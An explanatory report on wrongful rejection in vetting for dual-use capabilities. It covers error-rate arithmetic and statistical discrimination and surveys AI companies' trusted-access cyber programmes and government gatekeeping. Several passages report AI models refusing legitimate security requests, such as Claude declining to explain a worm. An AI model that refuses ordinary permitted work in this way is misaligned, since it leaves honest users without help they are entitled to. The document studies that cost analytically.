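# Who Is Wrongly Rejected When Access to Dual-Use Capabilities Is Vetted

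## What a wrongful rejection is and how it can be measured

A dual-use capability is a material, technology or skill that serves both legitimate work and serious harm. Vaccine researchers need live pathogens, but so would someone planning a biological attack. Software that helps a bank find the holes in its own network can also help a thief find them. Governments and companies therefore vet the people who ask for these capabilities. A screener, who may be an official, a compliance department or increasingly software, gathers information about each applicant and decides whether to grant access. A wrong admission gives access to someone who goes on to misuse it. A wrongful rejection refuses, removes or puts off a legitimate applicant who would have caused no harm. While wrong admissions can end in court cases and inquiries, wrongful rejections mostly leave no record, so it is hard to say how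 many there are or whether they fall more heavily on some countries and institutions than on others.

Several regimes vet people in this way. Banks must by law establish who a customer is and what risk they pose, through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and some respond by de-risking, which means dropping a whole class of customers instead of assessing each one. US laboratories that want to hold select agents, a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, must register with the government and put their staff through a security check. Companies that make DNA to order compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and ask who the buyer is. Exporters of dual-use technology need a licence, which in the United States comes from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) notes that the departments of Defense, Energy and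 State also help review the applications. US law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's country, a "deemed export". Consular officers vet foreign students and scientists before issuing visas. Many such procedures now include an automated identity check, in which software compares a face with the photograph on a document. The newest regime is the trusted access programme, in which an AI developer gives vetted users capabilities that it withholds from others. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs one for cybersecurity called Daybreak, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its own in *Cyber Verification Program*.

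### Four outcomes and three rates

An applicant is either legitimate or malign, and the screener either admits or rejects them, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows these outcomes for an invented case with 10,000 applicants, 20 of them malign, where the screener rejects 90% of the malign applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the legitimate ones.

| | Admitted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
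| Legitimate | 9,481 | 499 (wrongful rejections) | 9,980 |
| Malign | 2 (wrong admissions) | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 9,483 | 517 | 10,000 |

Three rates come out of this table:

- False rejection rate = wrongful rejections ÷ all legitimate applicants = 499 ÷ 9,980 = 5%
- Refusal rate = all rejections ÷ all applicants = 517 ÷ 10,000 = 5.2%
- Legitimate share of the rejected = wrongful rejections ÷ all rejections = 499 ÷ 517 = 96.5%

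People arguing about vetting often switch between these measures. A defender of the screen can say that 95% of legitimate applicants get through, a critic can say that nearly everyone it rejects is legitimate, and both are right. This is possible because the base rate, the share of applicants who are malign, is only 1 in 500 here. Even if the false rejection rate fell tenfold, to 0.5%, the screener would still reject about 50 legitimate people alongside the 18 malign ones, so 73% of the rejected would be legitimate.

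The United States has met this arithmetic before, in the screening of government employees by lie detector. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) took 10,000 employees of whom 20 were serious security violators. It assumed a test more accurate than polygraphs are in the field, set to catch 16 of the 20. The test would also flag about 1,600 of the 9,980 innocent employees, or a hundred for each violator. Accuracy and the pass mark both affect that ratio, but the council found the base rate to be by far the most important factor: the number of innocent people flagged per guilty person is about 1,000 times higher when 1 examinee in 1,000 is a serious risk than when 1 in 2 is. (How many wrongful rejections are worth accepting to stop one malign applicant is a question about the cost of each error, and people disagree about it.)

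Most regimes publish at most a refusal rate, which is generally not enough to work out the false rejection rate. But when malign applicants are known to be rare, the two rates are close. If only 20 of the 10,000 applicants are malign, at least 497 of the 517 rejected must be legitimate, however accurate the screener is. This inference fails where malign applicants may be common, and it doesn't cover people who never reach a formal refusal.

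### How equal trustworthiness can produce unequal errors

Suppose that the legitimate applicants in each of two groups average 70 on some measure of trust, and that the pass mark is 55. The first group has good records, and its scores have a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of them fall within 10 points of the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 7% of these applicants fail. The second group is just as honest, but its records are patchy because, for example, an employer is missing from the database or the screener cannot look up a university. Its scores have a standard deviation of 20, and about 23% fail. These are thin-file applicants, people about whom the screener can find few records, whatever their real trustworthiness. The screener bears neither group ill will and applies the same pass mark to both, but still rejects thin-file applicants more than three times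 as often.

The effect depends on the pass mark. At a pass mark of 80, well above the average, 84% of the well-documented group would fail, compared with 69% of the thin-file group. Noisy records harm honest people when the screener expects most applicants to pass, as is normal in vetting.

Economists have studied this since the 1970s under the name of statistical discrimination, unequal treatment that comes from poor information and needs no hostility. Phelps (1972), in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*, offered an early model, which Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated and criticised. In this model an employer sees a test score *y*, equal to a worker's true skill *q* plus a random error *u*. The best estimate of the worker's skill mixes that score with the average *α* of the worker's group:

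estimate = (1 − γ)α + γy, where γ = Var(q) ÷ (Var(q) + Var(u))

The weight γ is the reliability of the test and lies between 0 and 1. The noisier the test, the more weight an employer should give to the group average relative to the individual score.

Under the formula, an applicant with a failing score can still pass vetting if the score is unreliable enough. Suppose an applicant scores 50 in a group that averages 70, and the pass mark is still 55. If the reliability is 0.8, the estimate is 54 and the applicant fails. If it is 0.2, the estimate is 66 and the applicant passes. A screener who knew which files contained little evidence, and allowed for it, would therefore be more lenient about low scores in those files. Noise alone is not enough to cause a rejection, but it does so in the example above because the screener takes the raw score at face value.

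Aigner and Cain found two other ways that a less reliable test can lead to the same penalty. An employer who dislikes uncertainty will pay a group with a less reliable test less on average, even if the group is equally skilled. Or the employer may hire only the workers with the highest estimated skill, who rarely include those with an unreliable test because the estimates of their skill stay close to the average. In their extreme case, one group has a perfect test, the other has a worthless test, and the cut-off is the shared average. The employer then hires half of the first group and nobody from the second. A screener who asks for positive proof of good character, and treats a lack of records as a lack of proof, behaves much like either of these employers.

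The survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) distinguishes two meanings of discrimination. In the first, individuals with the same ability may fare differently because of their group, while the groups do equally well on average. Phelps's model produced this result, which Aigner and Cain declined to call economic discrimination. They kept that term for the second meaning, a gap between the group averages. The question of who bears wrongful rejections is about this second kind of gap.

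Aigner and Cain doubted that their theory explained much of the wage gap between black and white Americans. They argued that large firms can absorb the risk of a bad hire, that employers who mind uncertainty less will bid for the workers whom others undervalue, and that a large enough penalty should create a market for better tests. These arguments concern competitive markets and apply poorly to vetting, because a licensing agency has no rival that gains by issuing the licence it refused.

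Hiding group membership from the screener also does little to help. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) proves that the disparity can persist when the decision-maker is blind to the group, and that better information about applicants reduces it. The US mortgage market gives some idea of the size of the effect. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used the credit records of 50 million people to estimate that the noise in credit scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times higher for minority applicants than for others. Fitting a separate statistical model to each group barely helped, because the problem was mostly that minority applicants' credit files covered fewer loans or fewer years. In their simulations, equally precise scores would shrink the gap in approval rates by up to half, and nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would replace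 what they call inefficient rejections, in which lenders refuse people to whom it makes economic sense to lend.

### When base rates differ

So far the groups have been equally trustworthy. If they are not, a further difficulty arises, and no amount of care by the screener removes it. It came to light in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Reporters at ProPublica showed that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both were right and that, given the data, they had to be. In the county concerned 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended, and a formula ties the base rate to three other quantities.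 In the terms of vetting it reads:

false rejection rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [L ÷ (1 − L)] × c

Here *p* is the base rate, *L* the legitimate share of the rejected and *c* the share of malign applicants that the screen catches. The earlier example (p = 0.2%, L = 96.5%, c = 90%) gives a false rejection rate of 5%. Suppose another group of 10,000 has 40 malign members instead of 20. To be equally strict, the screen should again catch 90% of them, which is 36. For a rejected applicant to be equally likely to be legitimate in both groups, 96.5% of the rejected must again be legitimate, which requires 998 wrongful rejections. The false rejection rate is then 10%. Keeping it at 5% in both groups would require catching a different share of the malign applicants in each group or accepting a different legitimate share among the rejected.

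Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group (about 10% of the people given a 10% risk turn out to be malign), legitimate people have the same average score in both groups, and malign people do too. A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a panel of officials as well as to an algorithm.

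Some writers conclude that unequal false rejection rates are poor evidence of unfairness. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that when risk is distributed differently in two groups, a single threshold will usually produce different error rates, which reflect the distributions more than the quality of the decisions. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) holds that the real signs of unfairness are miscalibrated scores and unjustified differences in threshold. This seems right, but it does not excuse the treatment of thin-file applicants in the earlier example. A score of 50 indicated less risk in a thin file than in a full one, so the scores were miscalibrated and the screener fails this stricter test too. Defending unequal rates in this way also requires evidence that the base rates differ, and vetting is poorly suited to producing it.

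### The selective labels problem

A screener sees outcomes only for the people it admits. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name and uses bail as an example, since a court finds out whether a defendant would have returned for trial only if the judge releases them. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), D'Amour describes running into the problem as a student, while helping a small-loans company test an automated system against its loan officers. Repayment records showed who was right when the officers had lent and the system would have refused, but when the officers had refused and the system would have lent, there was no loan to check. D'Amour adds that the lender is hurt by bad loans, which it can see, while applicants are hurt by wrongful refusals, which nobody can check.

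In the example of 10,000 applicants, suppose a milder screen would have admitted 300 of the 517 people rejected. The records are consistent with any number of those 300 being malign, from none to all. Only outside knowledge, such as there having been only 20 malign applicants in total, narrows the range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows formally that the data in general yield a range for the error rates. Getting a single figure requires assuming that the records include everything relevant that the screener relied on, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of admission, which is false if a rule bars a whole nationality.

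Lenders have found partial solutions to this problem. Blattner and Nelson looked at how rejected mortgage applicants repaid other debts, such as car loans. They also used the fact that US banks lend more freely just before regulators examine their record of serving local communities. Some people who would normally have just missed approval got mortgages at those times, and their repayments showed how risky they were. The 2017 paper on bail similarly used differences between lenient and strict judges. All these methods need an outcome that happens often enough to count, as mortgage defaults do. Misuse of a pathogen or a hacking tool is so rare, and may stay hidden for so long, that we can learn little even from the admitted group. In the worked example, that group contains two malign people among 9,483.

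### The forms a rejection takes

The clearest form of rejection is a refusal, in which the screener considers an application and denies it. Even then, the applicant may learn very little. OpenAI states in its help pages for Daybreak that applicants who fail verification cannot retry or appeal, and that support staff cannot explain the result.

Some eligibility rules exclude whole categories of people before anyone assesses them. Some of these rules are mild, such as Anthropic's exclusion of free-plan users from its cyber programme and OpenAI's requirement that individual applicants be at least 18. Others are sweeping, such as a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models. Anthropic took the models offline in June 2026 to comply, as the Winnipeg Free Press reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during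 cybersecurity review* (2026). Refusal rates leave out everyone in a barred category, since they could not apply.

Delay can do the same damage as a refusal when the applicant loses a customer or a grant by waiting. According to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) to the head of BIS, export licences took an average of 62 days to process in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. The letter also cites reports that the bureau was holding some routine applications indefinitely, although the law requires it to resolve them or refer them to the President within 90 days. A pending application counts as neither an approval nor a denial.

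Withdrawal covers applications that end without a decision because the applicant gives up or the agency sends the file back. It can be far more common than formal refusal. A State Department official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that his office had received nearly 3,000 applications for arms-export licences to South Korea over three years, had approved about 82% and had denied three. It returned almost all the others without action, as incomplete or in need of more information. About 0.1% of applications were therefore denied, but about 18% did not end in a licence. The denial rate understates the loss because it leaves out the returned applications. The 18% overstates it, because some exporters presumably fixed their paperwork and applied again.

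Revocation takes access away from someone who already had it. In 2026, OpenAI removed a number of individual Daybreak accounts after finding a fault in its own verification process. It apologised and invited the users to reapply, with no guarantee of success. Members can also lose access over a technical requirement. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that from September 2026 individual members who did not set up a physical security key would return to the standard level of access. The forms of rejection can also be hard to tell apart. In a forum post, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, one user describes losing access because a paid plan had lapsed. After paying again, the user got the same message at each attempt, saying that either the identity check had failed or the account was ineligible, and could not tell which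 applied.

Wrongful rejection is hardest to count when people never apply. The National Research Council warned that fear of a false polygraph result might deter people from taking security jobs, and a scientist who hears that colleagues from the same country wait a year for a visa could also be deterred from applying.

Official figures mainly cover decisions. Britain's Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) publishes one of the longer series, and its *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026) covers licensing decisions for every quarter since 2008. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* cites the annual report of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which processed nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023 and approved 85%. The approval rate alone does not show how many of the remaining 15% were denied and how many were returned. Official figures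 report delay only as an average waiting time, if at all. They also omit people in ineligible categories and people who never apply, because neither group has a file to count.

### Indirect measures

Researchers therefore estimate the false rejection rate indirectly. One measure is the share of refusals reversed on appeal. Each reversal strongly suggests a mistake, but only some wrongly rejected applicants have the money and patience to appeal, and a system that doesn't allow appeals will have no reversals, whatever its error rate.

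In an audit experiment, researchers send in matched applications that differ in a single trait, such as the name or the country, and compare the answers. This is the most direct test of whether the trait itself matters. However, if screeners know from experience that applications from one country are less reliable, they may answer two applications that match on paper differently because of that uncertainty, and the size of the gap will depend on how strong the researchers made the applications. Sending invented applicants to a pathogen registry or a visa office would also be illegal in most places, so audits come mostly from banking, hiring and housing.

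Surveys reach people who appear in no official file, including those who gave up or never applied. Their results depend on who replies and on whether respondents judge their own cases fairly, and few rejected people say the rejection was right. A repeat test puts the same case through the screen again, or runs the screen on people whose status the tester already knows. It suits automated identity checks best, because the tester can know for certain whether the person in front of the camera is the one in the passport. An applicant's intentions can't be verified in this way, so repeating a judgement about them can show only that two officials disagree about the same file, which means that at least one of them is wrong. A second, closer review of a sample of rejected files can give a rough estimate of the wrongful rejection rate, based on how often the reviewer disagrees with the original decision.

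## How access to restricted AI capabilities is screened, and who is known to have been refused

Anyone with an account can use the leading AI models for ordinary security work, such as looking for mistakes in their own code. The models block requests that look more like an attack, which also stops some honest users. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in some code, which reads the same whether the user wants to fix them or exploit them. The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes asking Claude to explain part of a computer worm that targeted Anthropic's own coding tool. Claude declined and linked to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

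An access programme lifts some of these blocks for applicants the developer has checked. Rejected applicants can still use the ordinary model, so a wrongful rejection usually does less harm than, say, the wrongful closure of a bank account. The harm depends on what the programme unlocks, which changed several times during 2026.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 as a pilot based on identity checks. By August it had become Daybreak, which has two tiers, and OpenAI decides who enters each. Daybreak Blue covers defensive tasks, such as analysing malicious software or checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red covers work that imitates an attacker, including penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw).

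Individuals can apply only for Blue. They need a paid plan and must sign in with a physical security key; a passkey stored on a phone does not count. They must then pass an identity check. OpenAI has given existing members an extra month, until 1 October, to set up a key.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different process for organisations. They fill in a form, an outside company called Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself. OpenAI weighs factors including the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last factor has little to do with danger, so a small company with harmless plans could fail on it because few others depend on its security.

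Passing the check for Blue may not gain the applicant much. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports OpenAI's tests with requests for advanced security work, such as combining several exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for Red members, responded to 95% of these requests, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% and the version for Blue members to 2%. Blue does not cover exploit writing, so these figures are a poor measure of its value to someone who analyses malware. But an independent researcher who develops exploits gains almost nothing from Blue and cannot apply for Red, although OpenAI says that some individuals may hold Red as an exception.

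Blue also does not cover OpenAI's newer models. It relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red. The specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval on top of Red. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level of cyber capability, and the company acknowledged that restricting it would prevent some legitimate defensive work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports. OpenAI says it is working to relax Astra's safeguards for Blue users too.

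### Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Cyber Verification Program

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations through a scheme called Project Glasswing. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were among them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more members, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, in over 15 countries (Anthropic, 2026, *Expanding Project Glasswing*).

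Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This favours large organisations and populous countries. A country of five million people is unlikely to contain an organisation on which 100 million depend, unless that organisation sells software or services abroad. A regional hospital or a small country's main bank would rarely qualify, however trustworthy it was, and there would be no record of a refusal. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. The 200 or so members were at most 0.1% of that number.

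Some of the others can now use the model indirectly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products in which Mythos runs in the background. The customer gets a list of suggested patches, for example, but cannot give the model instructions. OpenAI similarly lets companies such as IBM and Cisco build its models into their products. Indirect access helps a hospital that only wants its software repaired, but it does much less for a researcher whose work is to probe systems in ways no existing product supports.

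Anyone on a paid plan can apply to the Cyber Verification Program. It had a single level of access until October 2026, when Anthropic divided it into three tiers and added Mythos models. The table compares these tiers with OpenAI's tiers as of late 2026.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, on some general models | OpenAI |
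| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing and exploit writing, with specialised models | OpenAI |
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of vulnerabilities | Anthropic |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing and exploit writing | Anthropic |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Anthropic, with the US government |

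Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. It sets no target time for Specialized Access. Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without a new approval for current models, so organisations that Anthropic picked in the spring for their importance now hold the access hardest to get by applying.

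The evidence for Red Team Access varies with the applicant. An established testing firm needs one item from a list that includes a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability, full membership of an international forum of incident response teams, and a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm with none of these must supply four things:

- business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
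- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted report, statement of work or client reference from the past 12 months

Anthropic has a route for applicants with little documented history, which many vetting regimes lack, but it requires more paperwork and excludes firms in their first year. The company's examples of accreditations are CREST, which began in Britain; CHECK, a British government scheme; and one from the US government's FedRAMP programme. Equivalents from other countries may also count. But Anthropic says that sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, speed up a review, and that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A tester whose qualifications appear in no public register is therefore likely to wait longer or be rejected.

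Some users are excluded for technical reasons unrelated to trust. Most customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, cannot yet join because Bedrock does not support the human review of flagged requests that the programme requires. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require users to adopt stricter sign-in and stop using the long-lived keys that many programs use to connect to the model. Volunteers who maintain free software may not have time to make these changes, which are routine for a large security department.

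If an applicant asks Anthropic for a high tier but qualifies only for a lower one, Anthropic grants the lower one. A rejected applicant may apply again after seven days.

Anthropic keeps its safeguards for research biology in all of these tiers, so a hospital approved to test its own network gets no extra help when its virologists ask about a pathogen.

### Countries and customers that count against an applicant

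Both companies also turn applicants away because of their location. OpenAI says that Daybreak "isn't available in every region" and that it cannot approve accounts for which the programme is unavailable. Its help page does not name the regions. *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in July that the company was also tightening restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions.

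According to the October 2026 version of the Cyber Verification Program's page, Anthropic considers the legal environment in which an organisation operates and the risk that someone will divert the capability or force the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The page doesn't name any countries or give a level of foreign ownership at which an application fails.

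These factors are reasonable to consider, since an honest company can still receive an order from its government. But most of them are facts about a country or a customer, which the applicant can do little to change. Suppose a hospital in a country with a coercive government would never misuse the model, and the government would never ask for it. Rejecting the hospital would be wrongful, even though the screener had judged the general risk correctly. Applicants also cannot tell from such a list whether it is worth applying.

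### The White House's trusted partners

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the US government a role in these decisions. The order asks companies to let officials assess new frontier models for up to 30 days before release, as Scientific American reported, and to work with the administration to "select trusted partners" for early access. Participation is voluntary. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, a classified threshold determines which models the order covers.

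Late that month OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers, whom it did not name. The Associated Press, in a story on ABC News, described them as approved by the administration. OpenAI said only that the partners' "participation has been shared with the government", in an announcement quoted by the Center for American Progress. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch less than two weeks later.

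It remains unclear who decides which companies get access. In July two people told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, a decision that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the White House does not approve releases by private companies, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because the administration could choose who gets early access without approving releases.

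CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration completed its framework in August but did not publish it. Forlini (2026) wrote in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner programme as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Organisations from the left and the right wrote jointly that month to ask for the framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Without published criteria, a company left off the list cannot show that it met them, and it may not know whether anyone considered it.

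### The UK AI Security Institute

The clearest case of a rejected institution is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It is a well-established applicant. According to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it has £360 million of public money, far more than its American counterpart, and in April it was the only non-American government organisation to receive Mythos for safety testing. It released its findings within six days of the model's announcement. OpenAI gave it GPT-5.4-Cyber the same month.

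The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that when a US order barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June, Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as reporting that this had never happened before with a major model, and that comparable American organisations got access. Anthropic gave no public explanation, but its announcement said that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model for now.

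A likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior official said the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the rule applied "because they're American companies".

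The administration withdrew the request within three weeks. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported the reversal on 12 October, and the same day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute would keep its early access. Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

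None of these reports mentions any concern that the institute would misuse a model. On that evidence, delaying its access was a wrongful rejection, though US officials could answer that they were only deciding who went first. Either way, the delay made the institute's testing less useful. A later test can still find problems, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out, but it comes too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch.

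The original decision depended on the institute's country, and its record made no difference. The institute was helped by having a minister who could raise the matter with Washington. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had reportedly received access to Mythos by June, but in September Anthropic gave it the older Mythos 5 while American organisations were using Mythos 5.1. Foreign hospitals and software companies that wanted the newer model in those weeks also had to wait, probably with nobody to lobby for them. Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 to applicants in its verification programme in October, and says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible for the top tier, in the United States and abroad.

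### What the published numbers leave out

Membership figures count only those admitted. Besides Glasswing's 200 or so members and the 20 early users of GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak had about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. OpenAI and Anthropic do not state on their programme pages how many people and organisations have applied or how many they have rejected. Without these numbers, it is impossible to calculate a refusal rate, let alone a false rejection rate, or to compare countries. Export licensing offices publish more than this, though their statistics also have gaps.

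The public names come from companies with a reason to publish them, and a company that fails the check has little to gain by telling its customers. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed 17 participants, mostly large American firms, including eight banks or asset managers. Accepted companies also announce their own access, as when SecurityBrief quoted an executive at ArmorCode, a security company, on the benefits of the company's verified access to Claude.

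OpenAI's later spending suggests that many small public bodies were outside the programme mainly because they lacked money or staff. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, which covers local government, water and electricity in the United States, as well as defenders abroad. It had earlier offered up to $1 million in credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help, to states and utilities affected by attacks on American water systems. Public bodies that were left out for lack of money or staff would not appear in a count of rejections, even if OpenAI published one.

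### The Daybreak Blue case

Daybreak Blue members are the only group of individuals known to have lost access and then failed a second check. On 19 August 2026, several of them wrote in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, that their access had vanished. One user had held access for more than a month, another since 11 August, and a third for a single day. Several said they had received no warning, and some found that the application page now invited them to start verification as if they had never applied.

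OpenAI then posted in the thread that a technical issue had ended access for "a limited set of users", who would get an email explaining how to verify themselves again. At least four posts describe new attempts that failed or ended in a finding of ineligibility. The system blocked one user from trying again after three failures. Another wrote that Persona's identity check succeeded but OpenAI's page marked every attempt as failed. Others could not start the check, even from the link in OpenAI's email.

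The fullest account, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), describes a user who lost access after more than a month as a member, without having changed account, email address or subscription. Support staff confirmed that a technical issue was the cause and told the user to apply again. The new application produced a message that the user's identity could not be verified or the account was ineligible. The user replied that OpenAI had already approved the account before its own fault. Support said it could not reset the verification, restore the earlier result or change the new one, which it called a "definitive eligibility result".

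This amounts to an accidental repeat test, in which the same people went through the same screen twice, some within days, and got opposite answers. However, the rules may well have changed between the two checks. OpenAI said it would judge the new applications under its "current eligibility requirements", and it had been tightening its restrictions that summer. The first approvals may also have been the mistake. OpenAI wrote that it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from the affected accounts, which could mean that the fault had let in people who did not meet the requirements. Or a software fault may have broken the second check, as several of the users believed, in which case their failures are not evidence of how consistently OpenAI judges applicants. A harmless user who ended up without access was wrongly rejected under any of these explanations,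 but only some of the explanations would make the screen itself unreliable.

The posts cannot show how common this was. The thread contains fewer than 20 anonymous posts, and one person may have written more than one of them. Users who passed the second check had little reason to post. We also don't know how many accounts OpenAI removed, and ten wrongful failures would be 1% of 1,000 accounts but half of 20. The writers do not say where they live, so we can't tell whether the second check failed more often for people from some countries. We have only the users' word that they were legitimate, although OpenAI confirmed the fault. The company presumably knows how many accounts it removed, how many of their owners applied again and how many passed, and those numbers would give the share of repeat applicants who failed.

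By November, OpenAI had relaxed its rule against retries to allow another attempt where the verification page offered one. Support staff still could not override the result or give details of the checks behind it.

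## Four views of how strict screening should be

People who argue about access programmes mostly lean towards one of four positions. Some would admit a small circle, chosen by list or by nationality. Others would check anyone who applies and give the most access to those with the best evidence. Many biosecurity researchers would let universities and employers vouch for their own staff. A fourth group, including security researchers whose requests AI models have refused, would restrict fewer capabilities or none. All four groups can accept that rejecting legitimate users and admitting dangerous ones both do harm, but they disagree about how much harm each error does and who bears it.

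### Weighing one error against the other

Let p be the chance that an applicant will misuse the access. If the applicant does misuse it, admission causes some added harm, H. If the applicant is legitimate, rejection costs the benefit, B, that they and the people who rely on them would have gained. On average, then, admitting the applicant costs p × H and rejecting them costs (1 − p) × B. A screener who wants to keep the total cost down should reject when

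p × H > (1 − p) × B

which is the same as

p > B ÷ (B + H)

Suppose that access is worth $10,000 to a legitimate applicant and that a misuse causes $100 million in added harm. The screener should then reject anyone whose chance of misusing the access is above 10,000 ÷ 100,010,000, or about 1 in 10,000. That includes an applicant with a 1 in 5,000 chance, who is 99.98% likely to be harmless.

Nobody can judge an individual that finely, so p has to be estimated from the share of malign people among similar applicants. In the earlier example, 20 of the 10,000 applicants were malign, which is 1 in 500 and twenty times the threshold. Letting everyone in would do far more harm than good. But the group that passed the screen still contained 2 malign people among 9,483, or about 1 in 4,700, which is also above the threshold. The legitimate members would gain about $95 million in total, while the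 two malign ones would do $200 million of harm. On these numbers it would be better to close the programme. If H were $40 million instead, the harm would be $80 million and the programme would be worth running. The screen and its 5% false rejection rate are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on H, which is very hard to estimate.

The rule assumes that the screener counts both the harm from accepting a dangerous applicant and the benefit lost by rejecting a legitimate one. A screener who bears H but loses nothing when a legitimate applicant is turned away is in effect working with B = 0, and will reject anyone who carries any risk. In a milder case, the screener earns $100 from each member and still bears the full $100 million, which lowers the threshold to 1 in a million. Banks face an incentive of this kind. The threshold depends on the ratio of B to H, so a screener who bears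 1% of the harm and receives 1% of the benefit will choose the same threshold as one who bears all the harm and receives all the benefit. By contrast, a company that publishes a model for anyone to download may bear almost none of the harm while gaining users and reputation, so it has reason to be too lenient.

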